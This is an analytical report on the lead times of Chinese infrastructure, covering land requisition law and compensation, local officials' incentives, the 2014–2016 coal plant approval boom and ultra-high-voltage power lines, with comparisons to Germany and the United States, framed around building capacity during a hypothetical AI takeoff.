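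The grid-connection queue also causes delays. A developer asks the grid operator for a connection, and the operator studies what upgrades the network would need and how much the developer should pay. Many developers then drop out, which can force the operator to redo the studies for developers behind them in the queue.

Only 13 percent of the capacity requested in the queue between 2000 and 2019 was completed, but the rest was not all rejected. Developers often submit several requests to find out which site has the cheapest connection, and never intend to build them all. The median time from request to operation, more than four years, is better evidence of delay, although it covers only completed projects.

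China avoids some of this waiting by accepting more wasted electricity. Its grid companies connect many wind and solar plants before the network can absorb all their power, then limit their output when there is too much. Texas's grid operator similarly requires fewer upgrades before connecting a plant and manages any congestion afterwards, which helps explain the state's rapid solar growth. For a country that wants to build quickly, this is probably the easiest American practice to copy, since it requires no new powers over land or courts.

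Germany's SuedLink power line has been delayed even though it is part of a national plan, parliament declared it necessary in a 2013 law, and a single federal agency handles the permits. The direct-current line will carry wind power from the north to the industrial south. It is about 700 kilometers long, the same length as the line from Inner Mongolia. The grid companies originally planned to finish it in 2022. After protests against pylons, parliament decided in 2015 that such lines should run mainly underground, and the companies had to plan the route again. Construction began in 2023, with completion then due in 2028.

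SuedLink, a 700-kilometer power cable in Germany, had a lead time of at least ten years, much of it spent satisfying people who lived along the route. Germany moved much faster when it lost its Russian gas in 2022. Parliament let authorities skip environmental impact assessments for gas import terminals and limited legal challenges. The first terminal, at Wilhelmshaven, opened less than ten months after the chancellor announced it. A floating terminal is a far smaller job than SuedLink, so the comparison is limited. Still, a democracy might not keep its ordinary procedures during an AI takeoff that its leaders saw as an emergency.

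### How long approval takes in practice

The best data on Chinese approval times are about a decade old and cover only coal plants. Ren and colleagues timed projects from the environment ministry's preliminary approval to final project approval. They compared 47 plants that the central government approved with 124 that provinces approved after taking over the decision in November 2014. Provincial approval cut the average time by more than half. In a random sample of plants from the five largest generating companies, approval times fell more for bigger projects.

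Under central approval, the average wait was around two years, though the step looks as if it should take a few months. That was about as long as the government's maximum construction time for a plant, which was 24 months for a 300-megawatt unit and 26 for a 600-megawatt one. When the provinces took over approval, the wait probably fell to less than a year.

Those figures leave out the time the company spent choosing a site, studying it and preparing its environmental documents. They also cover only successful applications. Because the records end in 2016, they omit any project that entered the process after the 2014 change and took more than two years, which makes the provinces look somewhat faster than they were.

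Procedures have become lighter since then, so approvals may now be quicker. But coal in 2015 was a special case, because provinces were eager to approve almost anything. Cross-province power lines still need NDRC approval, so the two-year average under central approval may be the better guide for them.

Local governments now try to shorten lead time by preparing projects early. Chongqing's municipal government listed 1,382 key projects to start, continue or finish in 2026, with planned spending of about 501 billion yuan that year. It held another 254 projects in reserve, worth 860 billion yuan, and ordered departments to shorten approvals and start work as early as possible. The reserve equals about 1.7 years of spending at the 2026 rate, on top of any unfinished work on the main list. If a takeoff doubled that rate and all the spending went to reserve projects, the city would use them up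 in less than a year.

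## Land requisition, compensation and local opposition

A city can start a reserve project quickly only if it already has the land. China has no private land ownership. The state owns the land in cities, and village collectives own most of the rest. Farming households have contracts to work particular fields. For cropland, these last 30 years and are renewable for another 30. Households can't sell the fields to a company that wants to build on them. Normally the local government must first requisition the land, taking it from the village in return for compensation and making it state land, before leasing it to the builder.

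The NPC Standing Committee last revised these rules in the *Land Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019). Under the previous version, *China Land management law 2004* (2004), builders had to use state land for almost everything except village houses, village enterprises and local public facilities. Zhu (2018), in *Sea of changes as China considers revising Land Administration Law*, wrote that the draft revision would end the presumption that any non-farm use of village land requires requisition.

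A village can now lease land directly to a company, but only if official plans already reserve that land for industry or commerce. The legislature's 2019 decision kept requisition as the default within urban planning areas, so a city that wants farmland for a new industrial park still usually requisitions it.

### How a county takes land

The law allows requisition on six public-interest grounds. Some are uncontroversial, such as military sites, schools, and energy or transport projects that a government organizes. For chip factories and data centers, the important ground is "large-scale development", which lets a city requisition a whole tract inside its planned urban area once the province has approved a development plan. Under Ministry of Natural Resources standards, roads, parks and other public uses should generally make up at least 40 percent of the tract, and companies can lease the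 rest. The standards also require two-thirds of the villagers or their representatives to agree to the plan.

The Inner Mongolia government's *内蒙古自治区人民政府关于《乌兰察布市集宁区土地征收成片开发方案（2024年—2025年）》的批复* (2024) approved one such plan for Jining District in Ulanqab, a city that has since become a center for AI computing. The approval does not name a company or industry.

Under the State Council's 2021 implementing regulations, the county must then post a first notice in the affected villages for at least ten working days. Once the notice is up, the county owes nothing for crops or buildings that people add to get more compensation. Officials must also record who holds each plot and what is on it, and carry out the social stability risk assessment, in which villagers are supposed to take part.

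The county then posts a compensation plan for at least 30 days. If most members of the collective think the plan breaks the law, the county must hold a hearing. After that it signs agreements with the people who own or use the land. Only then can it apply for approval. When it applies, it must disclose who refused to sign and have the compensation money available.

The State Council decides on any requisition of permanent prime farmland, a protected category that generally makes up at least 80 percent of a province's cropland. It also decides on requisitions of more than 35 hectares of other cropland or more than 70 hectares of other land. Provinces decide on the rest.

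A large data center campus can exceed these limits. The Chinese operator VNET plans to use 73 hectares in Ulanqab for 1.3 GW of computing equipment, according to Xinhua's *From potato capital to token city* (2026). A county that requisitioned all 73 hectares at once would need the State Council's approval. But VNET's total covers several projects, so the land may well have come in smaller pieces.

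Within 15 working days of receiving the approval, the county announces it and issues a compensation decision for anyone who hasn't signed. They can appeal to a higher authority or sue, but they can't sue the State Council over its approval. A lawsuit doesn't normally stop the project. If they still refuse to leave, the county can order them to hand over the land, but it has to ask a court to enforce the order.

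The two notice periods before the application take about six weeks. The survey and the bargaining have no fixed limit, so they probably determine how long a requisition takes. Before 2020, counties announced the requisition and dealt with compensation after approval. Moving these steps before the application adds to lead time, but it should leave fewer disputes when crews are ready to start.

The regulations also make an exception for disaster relief, epidemic control and similar urgent needs. In these cases, a builder can use land immediately and apply for permanent use up to six months after the emergency work ends. Beijing would have to stretch that wording to cover data centers in a takeoff, but Chinese courts would be unlikely to stop it.

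### Changes since 2019

The 2019 revision is still the latest, and the legislature's 2026 work plan doesn't include another. Two related laws are changing. NPC Observer's *Urban Real Estate Administration Law* lists a revision of that law for a first reading in 2026. A new farmland law, passed in August, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The farmland law requires anyone who builds on farmland to ensure that new farmland of equal quantity and quality replaces it, according to China Daily's *China bolsters development of farmland* (2026). This rule already applied to cropland. Xinhua's *China adopts new law to protect farmland* (2026) reports that officials will now also have their farmland records reviewed when they leave a post. The government wants to keep the national total above 120 million hectares.

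Builders who can't create replacement fields have been able to pay a fee instead, so the rule hasn't usually delayed individual projects. The province still has to find the replacement land, though. If a takeoff required huge amounts of farmland, replacing it could limit construction more than compensation would, because a government can pay people much faster than it can create good fields.

### What a household receives

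The old law based compensation on the value of the land's crops. The village received 6 to 10 times their average annual value for the land itself, plus a resettlement subsidy of 4 to 6 times that value for each person who had lost a typical share of the village's land. Officials could raise the subsidy if this wasn't enough to maintain people's living standards, but the total could not normally exceed 30 times the annual crop value.

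The current law requires governments to publish a land price for each area and update it at least every three years. The price has to reflect location, local incomes and demand for land as well as crops. Compensation must also maintain farmers' living standards, and governments must contribute to farmers' pensions.

Suppose a family of four loses four *mu* of cropland, about a quarter of a hectare (a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare), in a village that has one mu per person and where each mu yields crops worth 2,000 yuan a year. The second column uses the price of 62,000 yuan per mu that Meizhou, a city in Guangdong province, lists for one part of its central district.

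| | Old formula | Current price |
|---|---|---|
| Land compensation | 48,000–80,000 yuan | 99,200 yuan |
| Resettlement subsidy | 32,000–48,000 yuan | 148,800 yuan |
| Total | 80,000–128,000 yuan | 248,000 yuan |

On these assumptions, the family receives two to three times as much for its land as before, and slightly more than the old ceiling of 240,000 yuan. The result depends heavily on the value of the crops. If each mu had yielded 4,000 yuan a year, the family could have received up to 256,000 yuan under the old formula, and the new price would be no improvement. Some of the increase came before 2020, because many places were already using area prices.

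The family might not receive the whole amount. The collective owns the land, and each province decides how to divide the money between the village and its households. If the village kept all the land compensation, the family would get 148,800 yuan. But payments for crops, buildings and pensions come on top of the area price, as the Inner Mongolia government's notice specifies for its own prices, which took effect in January 2024.

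Compensation depends most on location. At the 2021 price of 510,000 yuan per mu in Guangzhou's central districts, the same family's total would be about 2 million yuan.

A data center company can afford even the high price. VNET's 73 hectares would cost about 68 million yuan ($10 million) at the Meizhou price and 561 million yuan ($84 million) at the Guangzhou price, while 1.3 GW of data centers costs billions of dollars. In a takeoff, a company could offer several times the official price to get signatures sooner. A heavily indebted county that wanted to prepare land before it had a tenant would find it much harder to pay that much.

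### Land for power lines and power plants

Grid companies rarely requisition the land under a power line. The village keeps it, and the company makes a one-time payment for the tower bases and any damaged crops. Farmers can usually keep working under the wires, but national rules forbid buildings and tall trees in a protective strip, which extends 20 meters on either side of a 500-kilovolt line.

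The tower bases take up little space. If a 700-kilometer line has a tower every 500 meters and each occupies 300 square meters, its 1,400 towers cover 42 hectares, less than VNET's sites in Ulanqab. An American utility normally has to acquire an easement, a permanent right to use the land, for the whole strip under the line. It negotiates with every owner along the route and takes those who refuse to court.

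The government can allocate state land, without charging for a lease, to converter stations and power plants that count as major energy projects, but a data center company normally has to compete for a lease in an auction or public listing. Work yards and access roads can use temporary permits, which last up to four years for energy projects that take a long time to build.

Desert solar bases avoid many of these problems because much of their land has no farms on it. But some of it is grassland, which counts as agricultural land, and herders can hold contracts to it for 30 to 50 years.

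### Industrial land prepared in advance

Many Chinese cities complete these steps before an investor arrives. A land reserve center or a city-owned development company pays for the requisition, clears the site and connects it to roads and utilities. Officials call the full preparation "seven connections and one leveling", meaning that the ground is level and the site has roads, water, drainage, electricity, gas, heat and telecommunications.

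In 2017 Zhejiang went further by introducing a system called "standard land". The government carries out environmental, geological and other assessments for a whole industrial area and publishes the conditions for each plot, including minimum investment and maximum energy use. A company that accepts the conditions has much less paperwork left when it gets the lease. Other provinces have since copied the system.

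Tesla's factory in Shanghai shows how much time prepared land can save. Tesla signed the lease for 86 hectares in October 2018 and broke ground less than three months later, in January 2019. The city had done most of the time-consuming preparation before Tesla signed. Shanghai was also exceptionally eager to have Tesla, so most companies are unlikely to get the same treatment.

Prepared plots would be the obvious sites for the first projects in a takeoff. But a plot with enough electricity for an ordinary factory would still need dedicated substations and high-voltage lines before it could power a gigawatt data center. Cities also prepare land that nobody wants. To discourage hoarding, the law makes companies pay a fee if they don't start building within a year and lets the government take the land back after two, but this doesn't help cities find companies for plots that were never taken.

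### How often farmers lost land and what they got

The best-known survey of land requisition is from 2011, when Landesa, an American land-rights organization, worked with Renmin University of China and Michigan State University to survey 1,791 rural households in 17 provinces. The government had taken land in 43 percent of the villages since the late 1990s. Farmers received an average of about 18,700 yuan per mu, but in more than a fifth of cases they hadn't been paid at all.

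Local governments then sold the land, mostly for commercial projects, at an average of 778,000 yuan per mu, more than 40 times what the farmers got. The difference was not all profit, although people often quote the ratio that way, because the city had to pay for roads, pipes and drainage out of it. The city also leases land for factories much more cheaply than land for shops or housing. Even so, the gap is too large for servicing costs to explain most of it.

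A Tsinghua University survey of about 12,500 adults, published in 2013, found that 16 percent of households, or about 64 million, had lost land or had a home demolished. The figure includes households in cities. Both surveys predate the 2019 revision of the law, so they can't show whether farmers now receive what the revised law requires.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences estimated in 2012 that land requisition and demolition caused about half of China's "mass incidents", the official term for protests and riots. In 2011, residents of Wukan, a village in Guangdong, drove out local officials over land sales. The provincial government let them elect new leaders, but the villagers recovered little of the land. In 2016 a court jailed the elected village chief for bribery, a charge his supporters rejected.

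Courts offered limited help. He Haibo, a law professor at Tsinghua, estimated in the early 2010s that people who sued government agencies won less than 10 percent of cases, and only about 2 percent in some provinces. A 2015 reform made it harder for courts to turn such suits away. Courts concluded about 199,000 of them that year, roughly 50 percent more than in 2014. These figures cover all kinds of complaints against officials, not just those about land, and the increase shows that access to courts improved, not that plaintiffs won more often.

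### The defense of requisition

Some Chinese scholars disagree with the critics about what is fair. The sociologist He Xuefeng argues that farmers on the edge of a city benefit from its growth, since they can receive cash and apartments that farmers in remote villages never will. Their land gained value from the city's roads and industry rather than from their own work, so in his view most of the gain should go to the public.

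The economist Zhou Qiren has long favored letting villagers deal directly with builders. Supporters of this approach can point out that local governments decide both what farmers get and how to spend the rest, and that farmers have little say in either decision.

He's argument is strongest where compensation is high and the city spends the income well. A family that receives 2 million yuan in Guangzhou may be glad to give up four mu. The argument is much weaker for a village that gets the Meizhou price for land that then lies empty. Compensation also affects how fast a country can build, because families who are happy with the offer sign sooner.

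### Protests that stopped projects

Local opposition clearly exists in China. The China Dissent Monitor, run by the American organization Freedom House, recorded 937 protests and other acts of dissent in the third quarter of 2024, about 12 percent of them by rural residents. Censorship hides many more, so the count is better evidence that protests happen than of how common they are.

Protesters have also stopped large projects. In 2013 the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation planned a 37-billion-yuan complex to process uranium and make reactor fuel near Jiangmen, in Guangdong. On 4 July the local government published the project's social stability risk assessment and gave residents ten days to comment. Hundreds of people marched through Jiangmen on 12 July, and the government cancelled the project the next day.

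In August 2016 residents of Lianyungang, a port in Jiangsu, protested for several days against a possible plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. China National Nuclear Corporation was planning the plant with the French company Areva, at a cost of more than 100 billion yuan. The city suspended its work on the site.

Both projects were still being planned, so officials lost relatively little by giving in. Both also involved nuclear fuel, which frightened people who had no land at stake. Protest had less effect on China's nuclear program as a whole. The Tianwan nuclear plant in Lianyungang has kept adding reactors, and smaller reprocessing plants have gone ahead in the Gansu desert, far from any large city.

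The halt on inland reactors has had much larger consequences. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, China paused new approvals, and when it resumed them in 2012 it allowed only coastal plants. Developers had already prepared inland sites at Taohuajiang in Hunan, Xianning in Hubei and Pengze in Jiangxi. Every commercial power reactor the government approved from 2012 through 2025 was on the coast.

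Safety concerns explain most of the halt, especially the risk of contaminating the Yangtze River, which supplies drinking water to a huge population. There was also local opposition, some of it from within the government. Officials in Wangjiang County, across the river from the Pengze site, asked for the plant to be stopped and accused its developer of understating the nearby population. Beijing could lift the halt in an emergency, and the three prepared sites would then have a head start, though their studies are now more than a decade old.

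### Complaints about data centers

Ulanqab, traditionally known for potatoes, has attracted more than 100 data center projects. A VNET manager told Xinhua that the area was "relatively desolate" when he came looking for a site in 2022. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA found potato farms being replaced by data centers. With so many projects, both descriptions could be accurate.

Water is a particular worry. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) questions whether this drought-prone region has enough for the data centers. Lee (2026), in *From potato farms to data centres*, adds that grazing land is disappearing and that there are concerns about local livelihoods. Cold weather reduces the need for water by allowing natural cooling for nearly ten months of the year, but farmers need water most during the rest of the year.

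These reports describe complaints but no protest movement. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) calls the process "smooth sailing" compared with the opposition American companies face. That seems right about how fast the projects move, but it is weak evidence that residents approve, because organizing a protest in China can lead to prison and local newspapers rarely criticize a project the city supports.

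### Eminent domain in the United States

American governments can also take land, through eminent domain. The Constitution requires a public use and "just compensation", which courts usually define as market value. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that economic development, a ground similar to China's "large-scale development", can count as a public use. More than 40 states responded by restricting such takings, though some did so only slightly.

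In the United States, an agency can often take land quickly by depositing its estimate of the compensation with a court, taking possession and arguing about the price later. American owners are in a stronger position than those in China mainly because a court or jury can set the price independently, based on what a buyer would pay rather than on a government table of rates.

Most American data center developers buy land from willing sellers, without using eminent domain, and often pay far more than its value as farmland. They then apply to the local government for zoning approval, and neighbors can fight the project at that stage and sometimes defeat it. In Ulanqab, by contrast, the local government that would hear neighbors' objections is also trying to attract the data centers.

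## Studies of why local officials favor construction

Local officials in China often want to build even when there is little sign that anyone needs the result. Researchers mainly explain this by suggesting that superiors may promote officials whose areas grow quickly, or that construction may bring in money that local governments badly need. If officials build to advance their careers, Beijing could steer them towards power plants and data centers in a takeoff by changing what it rewards. But if they build for money, new instructions would achieve little in a county that can't borrow any more.

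### Growth and promotion

According to the promotion hypothesis, Chinese officials compete for promotion by raising economic growth. Each level of the Communist Party largely controls appointments at the level below, so a province's leaders can compare their cities' growth rates and promote the mayor whose city grew fastest. Construction raises growth quickly because spending on a road or factory counts towards GDP while crews are building it, even if nobody uses it later. Officials often change posts within a few years, so they have little reason to wait for slower investments to pay off.

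The best-known evidence is Li and Zhou's *Political turnover and economic performance* (2005). They followed 254 provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995, both governors and the party secretaries who outrank them. Their statistical model treated losing office, staying at the same level and promotion as three ordered outcomes. Leaders whose provinces had average growth one standard deviation above the mean were 15 percent more likely to be promoted and 30 percent less likely to lose office. These are relative changes, so a leader with an 8 percent chance of promotion in a given year would have about a 9 percent chance instead.

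That is a fairly small reward, and it might not be a reward for growth. Top leaders could have sent their favorites to provinces that were about to boom, or directed money to provinces their favorites already ran.

Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, looked for the same pattern in the Party's Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior officials. The Party reveals only part of the members' ranking, so they used a method that handles incomplete ranks. They found no evidence that strong growth led to a higher rank at any party congress of the reform era. Ties to top leaders, education and the amount of revenue a province collected all helped. Officials may therefore still have a career motive to build, since new factories pay taxes.

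Su and Tao (2024), in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, extended the evidence on provincial leaders to the years 1978 to 2020. When a new top leader takes over, an official who once worked with him gains a powerful ally without becoming more capable. Su and Tao used these changes to separate the effect of connections from that of talent, comparing the same official at different times. Having worked closely with Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao or Xi Jinping improved an official's chances of promotion, but economic growth did not, in decades of either fast or slow growth.

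This method can't rule out that the Party selects talented people, because it controls for any ability that stays constant through an official's career. But it tests whether extra effort to raise growth helps officials advance, which is more relevant to construction.

Su and Tao also argue that the Party's formal assessments of officials don't work as the hypothesis requires. Growth makes up a small part of the assessment, the final rating depends on the opinions of colleagues and superiors, and no rule ties the rating to promotion. The Party extended these assessments to all levels only in 1998, after Li and Zhou's data end.

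Su and Tao's review includes 13 studies that test whether economic performance helps officials get promoted. Three find that it generally does, four find no effect from growth, and six find a benefit only for certain posts, periods or types of official. Li and Zhou's study is one of the three, but Tao and other colleagues reported in 2010 that its result disappeared once they corrected errors in the data.

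The evidence supports the hypothesis more strongly at lower levels of government. All three studies in the review that include county leaders find that economic performance helps those leaders. Counties also do much of the work of assembling land for projects.

Researchers disagree about whether superiors promote city leaders for economic growth. Wiebe, in *Essays in Chinese political economy*, found no evidence that they do. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), Wiebe rechecked published studies that had found such an effect and concluded that their results were fragile or came from data errors. But Chen (2025), in *Growth at the Margin*, estimated that beating the official growth target raises a city leader's chance of promotion by 9 to 10 percent for each unit, presumably a percentage point, above the target. Chen also found suspiciously many cities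 just above their targets. Some leaders may have worked harder to reach them, while others may have adjusted the statistics.

Officials may believe that growth leads to promotion even if it doesn't, so it is useful to look directly at what they build. *Bureaucrat promotion land expropriation and economic performance* (2021) compares party secretaries who have few rivals for promotion, and so a better chance of winning it, with those who have many. Under secretaries with fewer rivals, construction employment grew faster and satellite images showed faster urban growth. When the group of rivals was one standard deviation smaller, residents were 14 percent more likely to lose farmland to the government. The land data rely on people's memories, but they are consistent with the satellite images, which don't.

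By contrast, Pang, Keng and Zhang found in *Does performance competition impact China's leadership behaviour?* that competition for promotion had no significant effect on how local leaders behaved. Career incentives probably encourage building in some cities and counties, but the evidence is too mixed to treat them as the main reason China builds so much.

Officials can also use land to win favor with Party leaders. Chen and Kung reported in 2019 that companies tied to relatives of Politburo members, the Party's top leaders, bought land at large discounts, and that provincial party secretaries who gave the discounts were more likely to be promoted. Manso (2026) rechecked the data in *Are Princelings Truly Busted?* and found that nearly a third of the 1.2 million land sales were duplicates. Removing them barely changed the discount, which was about 55 percent compared with nearby plots. A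 local leader may therefore have a career reason to sell land cheaply to a politically connected company, even if its project does little for growth.

### Land, taxes and borrowing

The financial motive is easier to establish. In 2024 local governments did about 86 percent of China's budget spending but collected only about 54 percent of its revenue. Transfers from Beijing fill most of the gap. This imbalance dates largely from a 1994 tax reform that gave the central government a much larger share of revenue but did not transfer a matching share of local duties to it.

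Cities raised much of the rest by leasing requisitioned land at a profit, a practice known as land finance. They charge factories much less than housing developers because factories, unlike apartment blocks, can move to another city. They hope to recover the discount through taxes and jobs. Local governments keep half of value-added tax and 40 percent of most corporate income tax.

Suppose a city requisitions 1,000 mu of land at the Meizhou price of 62,000 yuan per mu and spends another 200,000 yuan per mu to prepare it. It uses 400 mu for roads and parks, and leases 500 mu to factories at 150,000 yuan per mu and 100 mu for housing at 3 million yuan per mu. All the prices except the Meizhou price are assumptions.

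| | Normal housing market | Housing land at half price |
|---|---|---|
| Requisition and preparation | −262 million yuan | −262 million yuan |
| Factory leases | 75 million yuan | 75 million yuan |
| Housing leases | 300 million yuan | 150 million yuan |
| Result | +113 million yuan | −37 million yuan |

The factory land loses money in both cases, and in the normal market, revenue from a small area of housing covers the loss. A housing boom could therefore help fund industrial parks, and a slump can leave a city unable to prepare land for a chip factory.

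Cities also borrow against future land income. Until 2015 the law generally barred local governments from borrowing directly, so they set up companies, known as local government financing vehicles, to borrow for them. A city would transfer land to its vehicle, which used it as collateral for loans to build roads, pipes and industrial parks. If the new roads raised the value of nearby land, the city could lease that land to help repay the loans. Otherwise the vehicle had to borrow again. The International Monetary Fund estimates that these companies' debts have grown to roughly half of China's annual GDP.

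Some cities take a stake in the companies they want to attract. In 2020 investors led by the city of Hefei put 7 billion yuan into the electric car maker NIO, which was short of cash, for about 24 percent of its Chinese business. NIO moved its Chinese headquarters to Hefei, and the investors later sold much of the stake at a profit. Other cities have tried to copy Hefei and lost money, including on chip projects that never produced anything. This kind of investment can get a factory started before private investors are ready to fund it, which would be valuable in a takeoff. But it also gives the city a financial reason to keep supporting a bad project.

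### The coal boom of 2014 to 2016

On 31 October 2014 the State Council revised its investment catalogue and gave the power to approve coal plants to provincial officials, who already wanted to expand the industry. The central government had approved about 85 percent of new coal capacity in the preceding months, but by the following April it was approving none.

Ren and colleagues collected 313 approvals from government websites, company websites and news reports. Their totals for the 17 months on either side of the change are:

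| | June 2013 to October 2014 | November 2014 to March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects approved | 56 | 253 |
| Capacity approved | 57 GW | 240 GW |
| Average size | 1,026 MW | 947 MW |

Nearly 200 GW of this came in 2015, when China's coal power capacity was about 884 GW. The average approval also took less than half as long as before.

Total approved capacity rose about fourfold. Ren and colleagues estimate that approvals were about three times as high under provincial control, after adjusting for plant profits, past running hours, the season and lasting differences between provinces.

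### Why companies wanted more coal plants than China needed

Provinces could approve so many plants only because companies kept applying to build them. Ren and colleagues explain this with a model of a company choosing how much capacity to build. The government set one electricity price for a province's coal plants and gave them roughly equal running hours:

hours per plant = demand for coal power ÷ total coal capacity

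The company keeps adding capacity until the profit from one more unit equals its cost:

expected hours × (electricity price − fuel cost) = construction cost + approval cost

Provincial approval reduced the last term. Coal prices also fell, and the government was slow to lower electricity prices, so the profit on the left increased.

The rule on equal hours made the problem much worse. Suppose a province has 10 GW of coal plants and needs 50 TWh from them each year, so each plant runs for 5,000 hours. If a company adds 1 GW and demand stays the same, every plant now runs for about 4,545 hours. The new plant sells about 4.5 TWh, all of which the older plants would otherwise have sold. At the average margin in the data, about 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour after fuel, its owner would earn roughly 880 million yuan a year towards the cost of the plant, while the province would get no extra electricity.

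Companies understood the problem but had no reason to build less. The head of one coal plant told Ren and colleagues that if his company didn't build under these rules, others would. In the model, companies also ignore how their own new plant will reduce every plant's operating hours, an assumption the researchers checked with people in the industry. Ignoring this effect was reasonable after decades in which plants averaged more than 5,000 hours a year, but it became expensive when demand grew more slowly.

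### Why provinces said yes

A new plant brought a province jobs, tax revenue and growth, while the costs of having too many plants came later and fell partly on others. Ren and colleagues point out on VoxEU, a website for economists, that the official who approved a plant might have moved elsewhere by the time the surplus became obvious.

*Provincial Preferences and Mismatched Political Incentives Slow China's Clean Energy Transition* (Alkon and Wong, 2017) describes other motives, drawing partly on interviews. State banks offered very cheap loans. Coal plants brought in more local tax than wind and solar farms, which had tax exemptions. Provinces also preferred to generate their own electricity, because buying it from a neighbor would move the output and tax revenue there.

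Provincial leaders could also influence builders. State-owned companies earned more than 90 percent of the power industry's revenue in 2010, and provinces were the leading shareholders in many of them. *Political turnover ownership and corporate investment* finds that investment rates at state-owned and private firms diverge after a province changes its leader, which suggests that this influence extends beyond the power industry.

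Provinces with large coal mines had an additional reason to approve plants, since the plants would buy local coal. After November 2014, each additional million tons of monthly coal production went with about 15 MW more capacity approved per month. Before then, production had made no clear difference. Ren and colleagues use this result to estimate how much of the 2015 boom came from local coal interests. The average province produced about 10 million tons a month, so across 30 provinces:

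15 MW × 10 × 12 months × 30 provinces = 54,000 MW, or 54 GW

The 54 GW is about a quarter of the capacity approved that year. It is extrapolated from a statistical relationship, so nobody can identify the particular plants. Coal provinces also had cheap fuel, and national planners wanted some of them to export power to the coast. Part of the 54 GW may reflect those plans rather than lobbying by mines or officials' hopes of promotion.

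### How much the coal study can prove

Every province gained the new authority in the same month, so none remained under central approval to show what would have happened without the change. The before-and-after comparison therefore relies on the researchers having accounted for everything else that changed around the same time.

In March 2015 the central government also let provinces approve coal plants' environmental assessments. Alkon and Wong found that environmental approvals then rose from 3.8 to 11.4 plants a month, although the capacity approved only doubled because the plants were smaller. The average approval time fell from 25 to 18 days. Ren and colleagues' estimate probably includes some of this change's effect.

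In November 2015 the NDRC announced that coal units built after March 2017 would no longer have guaranteed hours. This gave developers a reason to start early, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge in a note to their VoxEU article. But the announcement came a year after provinces took over approvals, so it can't explain the first 12 months of the boom.

The evidence that provincial control caused much of the surge is strong. Approvals jumped soon after the change and took less time, and the increase was largest in provinces that had the most to gain from coal. The exact threefold figure is less certain. The study also can't show whether officials wanted promotion, tax revenue or local jobs, because a new coal plant would help with all three.

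### Beijing's attempt to stop the boom

The central government began restricting coal plants in March 2016. In April it told 13 provinces to delay approvals and 15 to delay construction that hadn't begun. It also started issuing annual warnings, and provinces with a "red light" had to suspend new approvals. In January 2017 it cancelled more than 100 planned or partly built plants. Alkon and Wong put the cancelled plants at 120 GW, while Ren and colleagues give 90 GW for cancellations and suspensions over 2016 and 2017. The two counts probably cover different lists of plants.

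The restrictions still let provinces approve plants that supplied heating or exported power, and Alkon and Wong cite evidence that work continued on some plants despite the bans. Ren and colleagues cite a Chinese estimate that nearly half of China's coal power plants lost money in 2018.

Approvals sped up in this case because Beijing delegated them to the provinces, and Beijing then had to slow them down itself. It took about 17 months to start doing so, by which time the provinces had approved 240 GW. In a takeoff, Beijing could delegate approvals again and would probably get a similar rush of projects, but it would have to accept that some would be in the wrong places or have no customers, as has already happened with some data centers.

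Local officials' enthusiasm for construction also seems to depend on signals from Beijing, since coal permits surged in 2022 and 2023 even though the provinces' authority to approve projects had not changed.

### Weaker finances and tighter rules by 2026

The housing slump has reduced local governments' income from land leases, which fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024, and fell again in 2025. When developers stopped bidding, local governments' financing vehicles bought some of the land, so part of the remaining income was borrowed money.

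In late 2024 the central government announced a 10-trillion-yuan program to replace local governments' off-budget debts with official bonds at lower interest rates. The program gives cities more time to repay, but most of the money refinances old projects. In return, the central government has tightened its control of new borrowing. It was already restricting projects in 12 heavily indebted provinces.

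The central government has also limited what cities can offer to lure factories from one another. Regulations that took effect in August 2024 forbid local rules that give particular companies tax breaks or subsidies without a legal basis or the State Council's approval. In January 2025 the State Council's office told local governments not to set up investment funds for the purpose of attracting companies, though cities can still invest in businesses.

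These rules became part of a wider campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for competition so intense that companies keep expanding and cutting prices until hardly anyone makes money. Solar panels and electric cars are the standard examples. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He also said that officials should be judged by the debts they leave as well as by growth and the number of big projects.

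Infrastructure investment fell about 2 percent in 2025, after years of growth. The new rules may have contributed, but weak local finances are probably a larger cause, because many cities couldn't have afforded to keep building at the old pace anyway.

Industries that matter for AI are less exposed to the housing slump. State Grid and the large generating companies borrow on their own credit and don't rely on land sales. Developers were still proposing many new coal plants in 2026, and Ulanqab has continued to attract data centers. But local governments would have more trouble paying for industrial parks, water systems and stakes in chip factories. In a takeoff, Beijing could lift its limits on subsidies within days, but it would have to provide much of the money through central government bonds or loans from state banks.

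## The record of ultra-high-voltage power lines

The housing slump has had little effect on long-distance power lines. By the end of 2025, China had finished 46 ultra-high-voltage (UHV) projects. They carry electricity from western coal mines, dams and deserts to eastern cities, over distances where an ordinary line would lose much of it as heat.

### Why higher voltage wastes less power

Two formulas give the heat lost in a line's wires:

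current = power ÷ voltage

loss = current² × resistance

A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, and the power lost as heat in the wires is proportional to the square of the current. Suppose a direct-current line sends 8 GW over 2,000 kilometers through wires with a total resistance of 16 ohms, a realistic figure for thick wires. An 800-kilovolt line has one conductor at 800 kilovolts above the ground's voltage and the other at 800 kilovolts below it, so the voltage between them is 1,600 kilovolts.

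| | 500-kilovolt line | 800-kilovolt line |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage between conductors | 1,000 kilovolts | 1,600 kilovolts |
| Current | 8,000 amperes | 5,000 amperes |
| Power lost | 1,024 megawatts (12.8%) | 400 megawatts (5%) |

The higher voltage saves 624 megawatts, enough to run a very large data center. But the builder has to pay for taller towers, longer insulators and bigger transformers, so UHV makes sense only for carrying a lot of power over long distances.

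### Direct current and converter stations

Most of the grid runs on alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Transformers can change its voltage cheaply, and engineers can connect towns along the route. It works less well over very long distances, because the line draws extra current to charge and discharge in every cycle, and the grids at its two ends have to stay synchronized.

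Direct current avoids both problems but needs an expensive converter station at each end. It suits links between two fixed points more than 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Dialogue Earth's *Sparks fly over ultra-high voltage power lines* (2018). China sometimes uses it over shorter distances, as on the 700-kilometer line from Inner Mongolia.

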